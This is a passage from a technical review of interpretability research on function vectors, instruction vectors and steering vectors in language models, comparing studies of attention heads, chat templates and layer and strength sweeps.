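| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 8% | 85% | 18% | 85% |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 17% | 82% | 17% | 73% |
| OLMo 2 7B, final version | 15% | 84% | 16% | 77% |

The best instructions work about as well as ten examples, so any weakness in instruction vectors doesn't come from weak prompts. For the two instruction-tuned Llama models, an instruction vector that scored 50% would recover about 55% of the gain from a real instruction.

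Instruction vectors work much better in instruction-tuned models than in base models. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B did especially poorly, which Davidson and colleagues attribute to injecting the vector at the wrong layer.

Davidson and colleagues first tested the two kinds of vector in different settings, injecting demonstration vectors into shuffled-label prompts and instruction vectors into zero-shot queries. The demonstration vectors scored higher. Much of that gap may come from the difference between the prompts, because the vectors of Todd and colleagues also did far better on shuffled-label prompts than on zero-shot queries.

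When Davidson and colleagues exchanged the settings, both kinds of vector did worse, and the instruction vectors lost more. They take this as further evidence that a task's representation depends on how the prompt presents it. But the demonstration heads were selected because they best overcome the ten misleading examples in a shuffled-label prompt, while the instruction heads were selected without that test. Selecting instruction heads by patching their outputs into shuffled-label prompts would show whether they can overcome the misleading examples too. In the OLMo models, however, the two kinds of vector scored about equally in the exchanged settings.

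### Which heads the two methods share

Each kind of vector uses 20 selected heads. The two sets share seven heads in both versions of Llama-3.2-3B and four in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Davidson and colleagues accurately call the sets mostly distinct, but the overlap is 10 to 12 times what chance would produce. Two random sets of 20 would share an average of 0.6 heads in the smaller model, which has 672 heads, and 0.4 in the larger one, which has 1,024.

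Comparing only the top 20 heads could also hide some agreement. A few heads have very large effects with demonstrations, while the effects with instructions are smaller and more even. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the average score of the top 20 heads is 4.8 times as high for demonstrations as for instructions. Because the effects with instructions are more even, small changes in the prompts could move an instruction head in or out of the top 20. However, the top instruction heads hardly changed with the length of the instruction or the type of uninformative text, so noise probably explains little of the mismatch.

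Davidson and colleagues conclude from the lower scores that the model spreads the work of interpreting instructions over more heads. The choice of baseline may also lower the scores. Restoring one head may do less after random tokens than after shuffled examples, because random tokens leave the model without the answer format as well as the task.

The heads common to both sets tend to lie in later layers. Their average outputs for demonstrations and instructions become more similar with depth, but are less similar than their outputs for short and long instructions. The model may process demonstrations and instructions differently at first and arrive at similar information later.

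### Exchanging heads and activations

Researchers can choose heads using one kind of prompt and record those heads' average outputs on another. Davidson and colleagues borrowed this idea from brain imaging, where researchers locate a region with one task and then record its activity during another. They built one mixed vector from the instruction heads' outputs on demonstration prompts and another from the demonstration heads' outputs on instruction prompts.

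Both mixed vectors did worse than the ordinary ones, but the one that combined instruction heads with demonstration outputs lost less accuracy, except in base models tested on shuffled-label prompts. As a control, Davidson and colleagues built vectors from the heads with the smallest causal effects, and these did no better than using no vector. They conclude that instruction heads play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while demonstration heads are less useful for instructions, and suggest that learning from demonstrations may be the more basic ability.

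The paper explains the asymmetry mainly by the average causal effects of the two groups of heads. The table below gives these effects in percentage points of probability.

| Model | Demonstration heads, demonstration prompts | Instruction heads, demonstration prompts | Demonstration heads, instruction prompts | Instruction heads, instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
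| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

Instruction heads have a larger absolute effect on demonstration prompts than demonstration heads have on instruction prompts, but the strongest effects on demonstration prompts are larger in general. The asymmetry reverses when each effect is measured relative to that of the heads selected for the same kind of prompt. Instruction heads have 16% to 25% of the effect of demonstration heads on demonstration prompts, while demonstration heads have 28% to 50% of the effect of instruction heads on instruction prompts.

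Davidson and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, pointing out that the median effect over all the heads in a model is higher for instructions, so demonstration scores aren't uniformly higher. But the median head changes the probability by about a thousandth of a percentage point at most, which is little evidence about the strongest heads. The accuracy of the mixed vectors is also hard to interpret, because outputs recorded on demonstration prompts may make stronger vectors whichever group of heads they come from. The evidence that one set of heads is more versatile than the other is therefore weak.

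### Adding both vectors

Davidson and colleagues also added both vectors at the same layer. This gave higher accuracy than either vector alone in three of the four main models, with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B again the exception. They had thought the vectors might interfere with each other because they had extracted each one separately.

Adding both vectors may work better than adding one because they carry different information, or because two vectors make a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues tested the second explanation by adding the same vector twice. In some models and settings, this did about as well as adding both vectors, so part of the gain comes from strength alone. Doubling a vector matched the combination less often when they exchanged the settings or chose the best layers, which is some evidence that the two vectors complement each other.

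The combination also counts some information twice, because the heads in both sets contribute to both vectors. A better control would tune the strength of each vector separately and compare the best single vector with the best combination. Without that control, the experiment gives only limited support to the idea that combining instructions with examples in a prompt helps because the model represents them differently.

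### Which stage of training produces instruction vectors

OLMo 2 is useful for studying when instruction vectors appear, because its developers released the model after each stage of training: the base model, then versions after supervised fine-tuning (training on sample responses), direct preference optimisation (training to favour preferred answers over rejected ones), and finally reinforcement learning.

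Demonstration vectors work in all four versions. Instruction vectors are weaker in the base model, improve after fine-tuning and again after preference training, and barely change after reinforcement learning. In the Llama models, the two kinds of vector share as many heads after post-training as before. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that post-training adds another way to infer tasks and leaves the heads used for demonstrations mostly unchanged.

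Accuracy with real instructions complicates this account. The base OLMo model answers 82% of the queries correctly with its five best instructions, and the later versions answer 83% to 84% correctly. So the vectors improved while the ability they are supposed to explain hardly changed. The base model must have some way of following short instructions that its function vector captures poorly.

Instruction vectors from post-trained models can also work in the corresponding base models. They raised the zero-shot accuracy of the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 7B to nearly the level achieved with the same vectors in the post-trained versions. In the Llama 3.2 models, they had little effect on accuracy or slightly lowered it.

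For Llama-3.1-8B, Davidson and colleagues had blamed the layer for the failure of the base model's own instruction vector, yet the vector from the post-trained model works at that same layer. The base model's later layers can evidently use an instruction vector, so the one extracted from the base model must also be flawed. Perhaps the base model's activations contain less information about the task, or the method picked the wrong heads. Recording the base model's activations at the heads selected in the post-trained model would help distinguish these explanations.

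### Heads whose outputs describe the task

Yang and colleagues selected heads by the content of their outputs instead of their effect on the answer. They used the logit lens, which Nadaf applied to whole activations, to convert a single head's output into its most likely tokens. In their main model, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, one head in layer 16 produces "cities" and "towns" after `The capital city of Japan is`. It produces the same words after `England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:`, which doesn't contain the word "city". For prompts about products and their makers, the head produces "companies".

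They call such heads lexical task heads and find them as follows:

1. For each of 17 tasks, list words that describe it, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms.
2. Convert a head's output at the last token of a prompt into its ten most likely tokens. The head passes on that prompt if at least one token is on the list.
3. Classify it as a lexical task head for a prompting style if it passes on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

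Retrieval heads must meet the same thresholds, but for the correct answer instead of the list. For a question about Japan's capital, a lexical task head produces "city" and a retrieval head produces "Tokyo". Yang and colleagues look for both kinds only in prompts that the model answers correctly.

On average, instruction prompts and example prompts share 73% of a task's lexical task heads. Some heads might pass on instruction prompts by copying words such as "city" from the prompt, but copying can't easily explain the heads that pass on both kinds of prompt, because the example prompts don't contain these words.

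The thresholds are lenient, though, and for many tasks the listed words describe only the type of answer, such as "city", "country", "currency" or "French". A head could produce these words without representing the relation between input and output. The antonym heads are better evidence, because "opposite" describes the relation itself. The choice of words seems to matter little, since similar heads were found using lists written by three language models.

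Yang and colleagues then tested whether the heads affect the answer. They averaged the lexical task heads' outputs over one kind of prompt, scaled them, and substituted them for the same heads' outputs on a bare query such as `Japan:`. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the outputs came from examples or from differently worded instructions. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though related tasks share many of these heads. The outputs therefore contain information about the particular task, and the model can use it whether it came from examples or instructions.

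The share of task performance recovered in this way ranged from 10% to 90% across tasks. On two-step tasks, such as finding the capital of the country where a park is located, it was 12% to 50%.

These figures show what the heads can do when researchers amplify them, which may be more than they do in an ordinary prompt. In a coding test, amplifying the "Python" heads by a scaling factor of 6 made the model answer a JavaScript problem in Python, and with a factor of 10 it only repeated the word "Python". Switching the heads off would better measure their normal contribution. If both instructions and examples then stopped working, that would show that the model depends on these heads in both cases.

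### An explanation of prompt sensitivity

A model can succeed with one wording of a task and fail with another. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on antonyms varies by up to a factor of four between prompts. Yang and colleagues suggest that different prompts use the same lexical task heads but activate them to different degrees. If the activation is too weak, the retrieval heads don't find the right answer, and the model may give a loosely associated one. For example, when asked who makes the Bluesmobile, the car in *The Blues Brothers*, it may name the film instead of Dodge.

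Correct prompts activate more lexical task heads and produce larger outputs from them, but this comparison is partly circular because the heads were chosen for their outputs on correct prompts. The effect of adding examples is better evidence. More examples activate more heads and increase their outputs, and in 14 of the 17 tasks at least one of these measures rises with accuracy. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* gives a similar account of function vectors, in which each example contributes a small task signal and the model roughly adds these signals together.

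Yang and colleagues also repaired some of the failed prompts by replacing the heads' outputs with amplified averages of their outputs on successful prompts. As the researchers increased the scaling factor, more retrieval heads produced the right answer, and each promoted it more strongly. This supports the proposed link between the two kinds of head, but it doesn't show that weak activation caused the original failures, since a strong enough task signal might overcome other problems too.

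Some failures seem to come from competing tasks. After `Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:`, the model answers "America" instead of "Dodge". The Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, so the second example could name either the maker or the country of origin. Prompts with this example activate the heads for companies less and those for countries more.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in a test with lists of numbers. The model picked the even number 94% of the time when the examples allowed only that rule, and never when they also fitted "pick the first number". The result is harder to call a failure here, because picking the first number is a reasonable answer when both rules explain the examples.

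### Whether the models or the selection methods differ

Differences between models can't explain why the two studies disagree, because both include the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. In that model, Davidson and colleagues found four heads in common out of 20, and Yang and colleagues found an average overlap of 73%. The studies also share many tasks, but their methods differ at nearly every step.

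| | Davidson and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies a head | Its effect on the right answer | Words describing the task in its output |
| Selection | Once, from averages over all tasks | Separately for each task |
| Number of heads | Always 20 | Every head above a threshold |
| Intervention | Adds one vector at one layer | Replaces each head's output with an amplified average |

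The averaging over tasks may matter most, because a head that is important only for naming capitals gets a low average score over 50 tasks, even if it strongly affects that task. Lexical task heads often serve only one task or a group of similar ones, so the function-vector method is likely to miss them, which could explain why they overlap so little with the top 20 function-vector heads. Ranking heads by causal effect separately for each task would show whether the lexical task heads are among the strongest.

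Different selection methods can pick out different heads even when the prompts stay the same. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) used only prompts with examples and looked for two kinds of head. Those that help the model recognise the set of possible answers lie deeper and attend more to the answers in the examples, while those that help it work out the right answer attend more to the query. The heads behind concept vectors are a similar case.

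Selection probably doesn't explain everything, because Davidson and colleagues used nearly the same method for demonstrations and instructions, apart from the uninformative texts, and most of the heads still differed. Yang and colleagues also regard lexical task heads as only part of how a model represents a task. It seems most likely that some heads carry similar information about a task whether the prompt contains examples or an instruction, while others respond mainly to one or the other. Both sets of results are compatible with Davidson and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of prompt use "different, partly overlapping mechanisms".

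A vector made from the common heads might transfer better. Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of lexical task heads one by one, at the heads' own layers. Adding up those outputs and injecting the sum at a single layer, as Todd and colleagues do, would show whether a vector made from these heads works equally well when extracted from examples or from an instruction.

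## Chat templates and instruction-tuned models

People normally use an instruction-tuned model through a chat template, which puts role markers around each message. Davidson and colleagues found that instruction vectors work better in these models than in base models, but their prompts ended in the plain delimiter `A:`. A vector that works in an instruction-tuned model with plain-text prompts may still fail when a chat template surrounds the query.

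### The parts of a chat prompt

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, print a complete prompt for the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Its parts appear in this order:

| Part | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Opening tag | Marks the start of an instruction |
| System message, between two tags of its own | "You are a helpful, honest and concise assistant." |
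| User's message | A question about a role in life-and-death medical decisions, with options A and B |
| Closing tag | Marks the end of the instruction |

The system message gives directions for the whole conversation, and the model's reply begins after the closing tag. Many later templates add a header before the reply. In Llama 3.1, for example, the header contains the word "assistant" and ends with a blank line, so after a message such as `Q: big A:`, the prompt ends with the header instead of the colon.

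The new last token also has a different function. In a plain prompt with examples, the colon after "A" comes before every sample answer, so the examples show that an answer belongs there. The end of a chat header comes before every reply, whether the user wants an antonym or a poem, and the model has learned to start a reply there, often with a few introductory words.

With a chat template, "inject at the last token" can mean injecting at the end of the header or at the colon inside the user's message. Injecting at the end of the header keeps the vector directly before the reply, as in the plain experiments. Injecting at the colon keeps the same text around the vector, but attention heads in later layers must then carry its effect forward to the reply. At the header, Hendel's replacement method seems riskier than addition, because the model may already have computed how to begin its reply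 there and replacement would overwrite that.

Chat templates also allow more than one way to format the examples for extraction. A researcher can put all the examples into one user message, or present each input as a user message and each output as the assistant's reply. In the second arrangement, a header replaces the colon as the marker before each sample answer. The two arrangements show the same examples but might produce quite different vectors.

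### Base and instruction-tuned models on plain text

Nadaf compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. When he injected each vector into the template it came from, the instruction-tuned version scored higher by an average of 21 percentage points for Llama, 9 for Gemma and 7 for Mistral. The instruction-tuned version scored higher in 34 of the 36 combinations of task and model family.

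Some of this gain does not come from the vectors, because instruction tuning also changes how well a model performs without them. The next table gives averages over all 12 tasks, calculated from Nadaf's published scores. Each cell gives the base model's value first. The last column is calculated from the unrounded averages.

| Family | No vector | Five examples | With vector | Points added by the vector |
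|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 22% → 27% | 56% → 64% | 47% → 68% | 25 → 41 |
| Gemma | 32% → 39% | 66% → 64% | 67% → 76% | 35 → 36 |
| Mistral | 19% → 21% | 39% → 36% | 44% → 51% | 25 → 31 |

In Gemma, the vector adds almost the same amount in both versions, and most of the 9-point gain appears without any injection. The base version also had little room to improve, because it already scored above 85% with the vector on six of the tasks. Llama is the only family in which the vector's contribution grows a lot.

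Llama's two largest gains are for naming a word's first letter (42 points) and an object's colour (36 points), the tasks where high scores are easiest to get for the wrong reason. Without them, the average gain is still 18 points. Capitals give clearer evidence, because instruction tuning raises Llama's accuracy on them from 66.5% to 92% with the vector, but only from 84% to 86% with five examples and from 8% to 14% with neither.

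The improvement on capitals has two plausible explanations. The instruction-tuned model may produce a better vector, or its later layers may respond better to the same vector, especially as the prompts already name the task. Injecting the base model's vector into the instruction-tuned model, and vice versa, would help separate them. Davidson and colleagues did this in one direction with instruction vectors, but Nadaf doesn't report such a test.

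He lists all 96 templates and describes how he built the prompts, but doesn't mention a chat template. The instruction-tuned models apparently received the same plain text as the base models, so the gains are evidence that vectors work in instruction-tuned models, but not that they work with chat templates.

His results suggest that changing the last token alone doesn't stop a vector from working. The antonym templates end in six different tokens, including "is" and an arrow, yet antonym vectors transferred between them with almost no average loss in base Llama. In all three model families, the average loss from changing the template was slightly smaller in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version (3.9 points compared with 4.3 in Llama), although the averages don't cover the same tasks. But the last token of each antonym template directly follows a request for the answer, and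 a chat header is less specific.

A direct test would be to extract a vector from plain examples and inject it into a chat-formatted query. Neither Nadaf nor Tan and colleagues report such a test, and the later studies of behaviour vectors described below don't include one.

### Behaviour vectors and changed system messages

A behaviour vector changes a general tendency, such as how willing a model is to seek power, instead of making it perform a task on an input. It also comes from contrasting answers and not from worked examples. Tan and colleagues take a question $x$ with two options and append the letter of the option that shows the behaviour, $y^+$. They record the activation at that letter, do the same with the other letter, $y^-$, and average the differences over a dataset $D$:

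$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D}\big[h_\ell(x,y^+) - h_\ell(x,y^-)\big]$$

They then add the vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measure how the model's preference for the behaviour's letter changes. The preference is the difference between the two letters' logits, the scores the model converts into probabilities. The vector's steerability is the slope of this preference against strength.

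The experiments cover 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. One dataset concerns whether the model believes that humans are watching it. The researchers added the sentence "You believe you are being watched by humans", or its opposite, either in place of the standard system message or at the start of the user's message. They extracted vectors from prompts in one format and tested them on prompts in another.

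Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the changed ones. The rank correlation was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. On average, though, the vectors worked less well after the change, especially in Qwen.

A high rank correlation doesn't mean that the vectors kept their strength. If every vector lost half its effect, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. Tan and colleagues also use a more informative measure, relative steerability. It divides the effect of a vector from format A on prompts in format B by the effect of a vector extracted from format B itself:

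$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}$$

For instance, if the slopes are 0.6 and 1.0, the vector from the other format has 60% of the native vector's effect. The researchers also scale all vectors to the same length so that a vector can't seem more effective just because it is longer.

Relative steerability tended to be lower when the model's unsteered preferences differed more between the two settings. The correlations were weak, at −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. If the same holds for task vectors, they could work less well after a move to a chat template, because a model that answers `Q: big A:` with one word in plain text may answer with a full sentence in chat.

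Another reason the system-message experiment has limited bearing on chat templates is that Tan and colleagues always use the standard template, for both extraction and injection. They change the messages' content about the behaviour but keep the role markers the same. The results therefore show that a vector can still work with a new system message, but not whether it can still work when a system message and role markers are added to a prompt that had neither.

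### Seven kinds of extraction prompt in one chat model

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, varied the extraction prompt but kept the test prompt format fixed, using the same Llama 2 chat model and 36 behaviour datasets. Their extraction prompts used the seven possible combinations of one or more of three elements: an appended answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five examples of such answers.

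All seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that shifted the model towards the behaviour on average, and none was clearly best. But vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Random variation in the training questions can't explain these differences, because repeated samples of 200 or more questions gave vectors with similarities above 0.99 when the kind of prompt stayed the same.

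Braun and colleagues attribute part of the difference to token position. They record the activation at the appended letter if there is one, when the model is about to predict what follows it, and otherwise at the end of the question, when the model is about to predict the letter. Position can't be the whole explanation, since vectors from the prompts without an appended letter also had similarities of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another.

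*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same model and datasets, shows a test prompt that ends with an opening bracket, just before the answer letter. A vector recorded at an answer letter can thus shift the model's choice when the researcher adds it at an earlier position. A vector recorded at a colon may likewise still work when added at a chat template's header.

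This reasoning applies better to mean-difference vectors than to function vectors. Behaviour vectors, like mean-difference vectors, come from a subtraction that should remove much of the information specific to the token position. Function vectors are computed without this subtraction, so they may carry more information about the colon into the chat prompt. Braun and colleagues expect their findings to extend to function vectors but leave that test to others.

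The success measure is also much easier to satisfy than task accuracy. A behaviour vector counts as effective if it raises one letter's score relative to the other's, even if the model still picks the same option. A task vector has to make the model produce the right word without a list of options. Even by the easier measure, behaviour vectors shifted the scores in the wrong direction on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the kind of extraction prompt.

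It is unclear whether the experiments used a chat template. The sample prompts in both the paper and the thesis have no role markers, although the model is a chat model. If the samples show the full prompts, the study compared only different kinds of plain prompt and did not test its vectors in chat-formatted ones.

### Crossing plain and chat prompts

The missing experiment would extract vectors from both plain and chat-formatted examples and inject each into both kinds of query. The queries should use neutral labels, such as `Q: big A:`, so that they don't name the task. The experiment would calculate recovered performance separately for each query format, using that format's few-shot accuracy. The next table shows an invented result.

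| Source of the vector | Recovered on plain queries | Recovered on chat queries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain examples | 70% | 25% |
| Chat-formatted examples | 40% | 65% |

Here the vector from plain examples does badly on chat queries, while the vector from chat-formatted examples does well, so the format mismatch is the likely cause of the poor result. If both vectors had recovered only 25% on chat queries, the problem would be injecting vectors into chat prompts in general. The first row alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish these cases.

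The comparison should include a chat prompt in which the assistant's reply already starts with `A:`. This prompt has all the role markers but ends in a colon, as the plain prompt does. If the vector from plain examples works at that colon but fails at the end of the header, the injection position is responsible. If it fails in both places, the surrounding template is a more likely cause. Extracting vectors once with all the examples in one message and once with each answer as a separate reply would show whether the arrangement matters.

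Because chat models often answer in full sentences, the experimenter should set the same output token limit for every prompt and inject the vector only once, at the end of the prompt. Scoring the first word separately as well would show whether the vector changes the answer or only makes the reply shorter.

Vectors for the wrong task would be a useful control here too, as would running the base version of the model on the same chat-formatted prompts. The role markers are mostly unfamiliar text to a base model, so if the chat format weakens the vectors' effect only in the instruction-tuned version, that would suggest the cause is what that model has learned about starting a reply.

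## Sweeps over layer, strength and token position

Injecting a vector into a plain or chat-formatted prompt requires choosing a layer, a strength and a token position. When an injection has no effect, the vector may contain nothing the model can use, or the experimenter may have injected it at the wrong layer or token. Researchers check this with sweeps, repeating the injection with many values of one setting and comparing the scores.

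### How a layer sweep works

In a layer sweep, the experimenter injects the vector after one layer at a time, from first to last, and scores the test queries each time. A function vector stays the same across these runs. In Hendel's replacement method, the vector changes with the layer, because the experimenter copies it from the same layer whose activation it will replace.

Here is an invented sweep for one function vector in two target templates.

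| Injection layer | Accuracy, template A | Accuracy, template B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 5% |
| 8 | 60% | 20% |
| 12 | 70% | 45% |
| 16 | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 10% | 30% |
| 24 | 5% | 5% |

The vector transfers well between templates if the layer is chosen separately for each one. With the best layer for each template, accuracy is 70% in template A and 65% in template B. Testing only one layer would give a misleading result, because accuracy is two thirds lower in B than in A at layer 8 but higher in B than in A at layer 16.

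Todd and colleagues ran such sweeps on zero-shot queries. Across tasks, architectures and model sizes, function vectors had their largest effects in the early and middle layers, and the effects dropped sharply in the late ones. The researchers take this drop as evidence that the vector triggers computations in later layers instead of promoting the answer directly. A vector added near the end would then fail because too few layers remain to work out an antonym or recall a country's capital.

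If the residual stream grows from layer to layer, as it does in Gemma 3, the vector's fixed strength could also contribute to the fall. A sweep at a single strength can't separate this effect from the effect of having too few layers left.

Todd and colleagues used one layer per model for their main results, about a third of the way through. This keeps the comparison between tasks simple, but it can favour one kind of vector over another. The plain average of GPT-J's activations scored 24.3% on antonyms at layer 12, but only 9.5% across the six tasks of the main comparison, apparently at layer 9. Layer 9 may have suited the function vector better, but the figures cover different tasks, so they don't show how much the layer matters.

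Davidson and colleagues followed the one-third convention, using layer 9 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and layer 11 in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 7B. This choice worked poorly for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the best layer for each model and test instead raised accuracy but left the overall pattern of results the same. It also showed more clearly the advantage of the mixed vector made from instruction heads and demonstration outputs. They also tried adding the instruction and demonstration vectors at different layers, but often found that using the same layer for both worked best.

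Even so, layer 11 isn't a bad choice for the base model in general, since the post-trained model's instruction vector works there. Davidson and colleagues note that different types of task may also need different depths.

### A search over 36 models

Da Silva and colleagues searched much more widely. They tested function vectors and Hendel's replacement vectors in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation in both directions between English and French, Spanish, German or Italian. For function vectors, they searched over three settings:

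| Setting | Values tried |
|---|---|
| Layer | Every layer |
| Number of attention heads in the sum | 2, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 |
| Injection strength | 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 |

In a model with 32 layers, that makes 2,048 combinations per task. Replacement vectors have no heads to select or strength to tune, so the same model needs only 32 runs per task. Da Silva and colleagues also report results for function vectors with default settings close to the original ones. These use a strength of 1 and either 2 or 16 heads in models up to 14 billion parameters (2 or 64 in larger ones), but they apparently still use the best layer.

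They summarise each search with two numbers. Peak recovery is the accuracy at the best setting, divided by the accuracy with five examples. Average recovery takes the mean over all layers before choosing the best head count $n$ and strength $\lambda$:

$$\text{peak} = \max_{n,\lambda,\ell}\ \frac{\text{acc}(n,\lambda,\ell)}{\text{acc}_{\text{five examples}}} \qquad \text{average} = \max_{n,\lambda}\ \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\text{acc}(n,\lambda,\ell)}{\text{acc}_{\text{five examples}}}$$

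(The formulas in their appendix divide prompt by prompt, which would mean dividing by zero whenever the model fails with five examples. The text describes a division by overall five-example performance, which is how the formulas appear here.)

Suppose a model with 32 layers scores 80% with five examples in the prompt, and a vector also gives 80% when injected at any of layers 8 to 15 but 0% at every other layer. Its peak recovery is 100% and its average recovery is 25%. The average mostly reflects how many layers work, and since injection tends to fail in late layers, even an excellent vector will average well below 100%. A low average means that the choice of layer matters, and the vector may still work well at the right one.

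The next table shows the percentage of model-task combinations whose peak recovery passed each level.

| Method | Above 50% | Above 75% | Above 90% | Above 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Replacement vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that neither method generalises across models. Even with the full search, function vectors failed to reach half the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations, and replacement vectors failed to reach it in almost a third.

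Searching over only the strength and the number of heads raised the share of combinations above 90% from 20% to 52%. Many function vectors that would have seemed to fail under the original settings therefore worked when the experimenters injected them more strongly or built them from a different number of heads.

In this table, function vectors beat replacement vectors only after a search over many times more settings. With default settings, function vectors passed the 50% level in 47% of combinations and replacement vectors in 69%, even though the default search for function vectors tried slightly more settings per layer. An experimenter with little time for tuning might do better with Hendel's replacement vectors.

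Replacement vectors had high peaks but low averages, which Da Silva and colleagues took as a sign that the method depends strongly on the layer. They found that the best layers varied widely between models and between tasks, and that some models didn't respond at any layer. Replacement vectors worked better in larger models, and reasonably well in all seven with at least 13 billion parameters. Post-training improved function vectors on average but made replacement vectors worse.

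### Strength and the number of heads

The best number of heads also varied widely. On the capitals task, a GPT-J vector made from two heads came close to the highest accuracy reached with any number of heads. In Mistral 7B v0.3, a vector for the same task had no effect until it contained 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's total. Translation from English into other languages was the hardest task type and usually needed 64 or 128 heads, while most other tasks worked best with fewer.

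These differences could matter for transfer between formats, although Da Silva and colleagues don't vary the template. Adding heads makes the vector larger and changes its content. A sum over half of the heads is barely selective, so it probably contains more information about the extraction format than a sum over ten heads would. A model that needs hundreds of heads on a zero-shot query may therefore produce vectors that transfer less well to a different template.

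*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, from Google DeepMind, reports that function vectors failed in Gemma 3 even though the researchers selected heads separately for each task and searched for the best layer. Low strength is the suspected cause here too. Hendel's replacement vectors worked in the same models at the same token, so the activations there contain usable task information. Replacement also avoids the problem of scale, because the inserted activation comes from the same layer and should be about the right size.

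Da Silva and colleagues' results on Gemma 2, the previous generation, give some reason to doubt that a larger multiplier would be enough. Function vectors had mixed success and did especially poorly in the 27-billion-parameter model, apparently even at strengths of up to 64. The selected heads may be the wrong ones.

### What the best setting can prove

Da Silva and colleagues don't mention choosing the settings on a separate set of words, so their peak recoveries are probably too high, as Nadaf's best scores are. For example, if a model gets 80% right with five examples, a vector with a true recovery of 80% has about a 15% chance of reaching 90% in a single test with 50 words, and a higher chance of reaching it at least once over many settings.

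This bias makes the failures more convincing. If none of 2,048 settings gets a vector to half of five-example accuracy, a poor choice of layer is unlikely to be the cause. The claim that about a quarter of combinations fail is therefore conservative, but the 52% of combinations above the 90% level is probably too high.

In Nadaf's study, by contrast, the same bias favours the main conclusion, which is that vectors transfer well between templates.

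The Google DeepMind researchers avoided lucky scores by choosing each task's layer with 50 development queries and testing it on the rest, which for most tasks meant 462 queries. The same procedure would work for transfer between templates, but the result would depend on which template supplied the development queries. If they came from the target template, the test would show whether the vector can work there after tuning. Taking them from the extraction template would instead show whether the vector still works without adjusting the settings for the new format, which is closer to what people usually mean by robustness.

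### The colon before the answer

Most injection experiments extract the task vector at the last token before the answer. To test whether other tokens also work, the DeepMind researchers copied activations from five places in a question-and-answer prompt with eight examples: the letter "Q", the colon after it, the line break before "A", the letter "A", and the final colon. They then used Hendel's replacement method to overwrite the activations at the matching token in a zero-shot query. They ran the tests on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated them on three Qwen3 models.

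On most of the 14 simple tasks, only the final colon gave a working vector, and vectors from other tokens had close to zero accuracy. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain this gap, because the researchers searched for the best layer separately for each token, although in Gemma 3 they tried only every third layer (every sixth in the largest model). Other tokens partly worked on a few tasks, such as naming the company behind a product or picking the first of five words. The researchers suggest that these successes come mainly from cases where the answer begins with the same token as the input.

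Linear classifiers trained on the other tokens' activations could identify which of the 14 tasks a prompt showed with almost perfect accuracy. Accuracy stayed high on just the word-list tasks, which share a vocabulary, so the classifiers weren't just recognising French words or names of countries. A classifier can evidently identify the task from an activation that doesn't make the model perform it when injected.

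If a vector copied from "Q" fails when inserted at the "Q" of a zero-shot query, the vector might lack usable information, or that "Q" might be a bad place to insert it. The researchers therefore also inserted vectors at different tokens from the ones they were copied from. Activations from the colon after "Q" partly restored the task when inserted at the final colon of the query, so they contained at least some usable information. In the Qwen3 models, vectors from the final colon also had some effect at several earlier tokens of the query.

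These results come from a single template, but they show that the extraction and injection tokens don't have to be the same. That is mildly encouraging for chat prompts, where the last token belongs to a header rather than the query.

Vectors also improved as the number of examples in the extraction prompt rose from one to 32, roughly in step with the model's few-shot accuracy. The exceptions were two tasks in which Gemma 3 had to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. The model improved with more examples, but even vectors from 32 examples recovered less than half of its accuracy. The researchers suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single activation may not contain.

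### How much of an answer one injection covers

A vector injected once may influence only the start of the answer. The DeepMind researchers tested this with prompts that ask for several outputs. In one task, the model gives the antonym of the first word, the capital of the second and the French translation of the third, so that "upper, Greece, artists" becomes "lower, Athens, artistes". A vector taken from the final colon restored performance on the first subtask but not on the later ones.

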